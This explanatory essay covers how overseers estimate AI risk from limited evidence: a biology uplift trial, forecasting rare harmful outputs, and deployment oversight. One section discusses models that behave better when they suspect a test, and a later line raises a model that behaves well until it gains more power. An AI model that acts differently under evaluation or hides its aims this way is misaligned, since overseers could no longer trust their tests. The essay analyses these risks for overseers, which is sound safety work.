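In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. They published the results in 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

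Such low numbers leave a lot of uncertainty, even about the models in the trial. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a hierarchical model and estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a new task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the uncertainty from moving to a new task, but not the uncertainty from moving to a new model.

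The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show that high benchmark scores don't guarantee success in the lab. Experts and superforecasters expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it, far above the actual results. But the reasons for the small effect may not last. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and many participants struggled to get useful help from them. Hong and colleagues expect both models and users to improve, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

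To see quickly whether the gap matters, overseers can check whether current models still make the mistakes that held participants back. If they don't, one possible reason for the weak effect no longer applies, but only a new trial could show how much difference that makes.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

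The doubt is reasonable because steady progress on the stages of a project can produce a sudden rise in completed projects. If someone has to succeed at all five stages of a project, a 50% chance at each stage gives a 3% chance of finishing, while a 90% chance at each gives 59%. A test that counts only completed projects would therefore give little warning. In the trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps even though it finished no more often. Tracking such steps would give earlier warning, though not of a new model that improved sharply at every stage at once.

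The size of the possible loss also matters. If an attack would cost $1 trillion and safeguards cost $100 million a year, the safeguards are worth having if they reduce the annual chance of an attack by at least 1 in 10,000. A trial with 153 people cannot establish a probability that low. This trial also measured only how often people succeed when they try, not how many would try.

### Projecting rare failures from small tests

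A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If 1 query in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while a million real queries would produce about ten such answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for using results from a small test to estimate the risk over a much larger number of queries.

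They first estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. One way is to generate many answers to the same query and count how many show the behaviour. A query that gives one harmless answer may still fail once in 500. They then take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line relating the score −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line estimates the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

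Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of p, the worst query's failure probability, towards zero by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails 0.01% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 0.1% of the time. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives −5.2 and −3.9, so the worst of 10,000 queries should fail about 0.6% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. Jones and colleagues also use such projections to calculate the chance of at least one failure across all the queries.

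The main test covered requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, some starting from only 100 queries, 72% were that close. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

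Whether an interpolated estimate is accurate enough to act on depends on the overseer's threshold. An overseer who can tolerate one failure in 1,000 has plenty of margin if the forecast is one in a million. If the forecast is one in 5,000, a tenfold underestimate would be enough to reverse the decision.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the straight line to continue, so the extrapolation is better founded than extending a trend by eye. But Jones and colleagues' simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and they assume that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for new models. The method can therefore extrapolate to more queries of the same kind, but not to new kinds of query.

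After release, an overseer can look for the second gap by measuring the same probabilities on a sample of real queries. If the worst of these queries fail much more often than the line predicts, the test queries were not representative. Jones and colleagues suggest this monitoring, which would also let a company update the forecast as queries arrive.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is a good neighbouring case for real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use.

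Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%. If suspicion prevents every failure, only the other 40 tests are informative, and they rule out only failure rates above about 7% when the model is unsuspicious. The overall failure rate in real use could then be as high as 3.6%, about 12 times the original limit, if half of the situations there arouse no suspicion.

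A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters when it is less common in real use and also changes behaviour. If the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary work, and for similar reasons, the tests would still resemble real use, however high the rate. Overseers can check the first condition by measuring suspicion on real tasks, and the second by giving the model the same task with and without the cues that make it look like a test. Both measurements may miss suspicion that does not appear in the model's written reasoning.

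Monitoring models in real use avoids part of the problem because overseers then see the cases that matter. Companies typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, so overseers cannot count on it to make up for poor tests.

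### What to do when the neighbours are too far away

Overseers can usually learn the most by gathering a nearer case. Waymo could stage construction closures on a private track, and biologists could repeat the trial with current models. This is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. If safeguards would stay in place whatever a new trial found, the money may be better spent on the safeguards. For outcomes that can't be tested safely, overseers have to use earlier signs of trouble, such as closures entered or laboratory steps completed.

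Moving in smaller steps limits the loss and produces nearer cases. Suppose a system has handled 1,000 tasks without a failure. By Sevilla and Erdil's formula, with tasks in place of years, the chance of at least one failure is 9% in the next 100 tasks and 91% in the next 10,000. An overseer who permits 100 tasks at a time will probably see the first failure while few people are exposed to it. This works when failures appear early and people can undo the damage, but it works badly when a company publishes a model's weights, which it cannot take back, or when a model behaves well until it has more power.

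Widening an estimate takes little effort, but it affects the decision only if the wider estimate crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the neighbouring cases suggest a 0.5% chance of failure. If there is a 5% chance that those cases no longer apply, and a 20% chance of failure if they don't, the estimate rises to about 1.5% and the overseer should run the check. Overseers need to state their reasons for widening, since someone who widens every estimate until it crosses the threshold will check everything and make no use of past cases.

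An overseer can also have the system defer to a person whenever an out-of-distribution detector flags a case or a conformal range becomes unbounded. This helps most when the person knows something that isn't in the record, such as a road worker who knows which lanes are closed today. A reviewer who sees only the same neighbouring cases is likely to repeat the system's mistake. If a review costs $20, a failure costs $10,000 and the reviewer catches 30% of failures, review saves money only when the chance of failure is above 0.67%. If the reviewer caught every failure, that threshold would fall to 0.2%.

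The overseer also needs the authority to say no and enough time to look properly. California's regulator had that authority, and it put the burden of proof on Waymo. The freeway restriction will stay in place until the company demonstrates that its corrections work.
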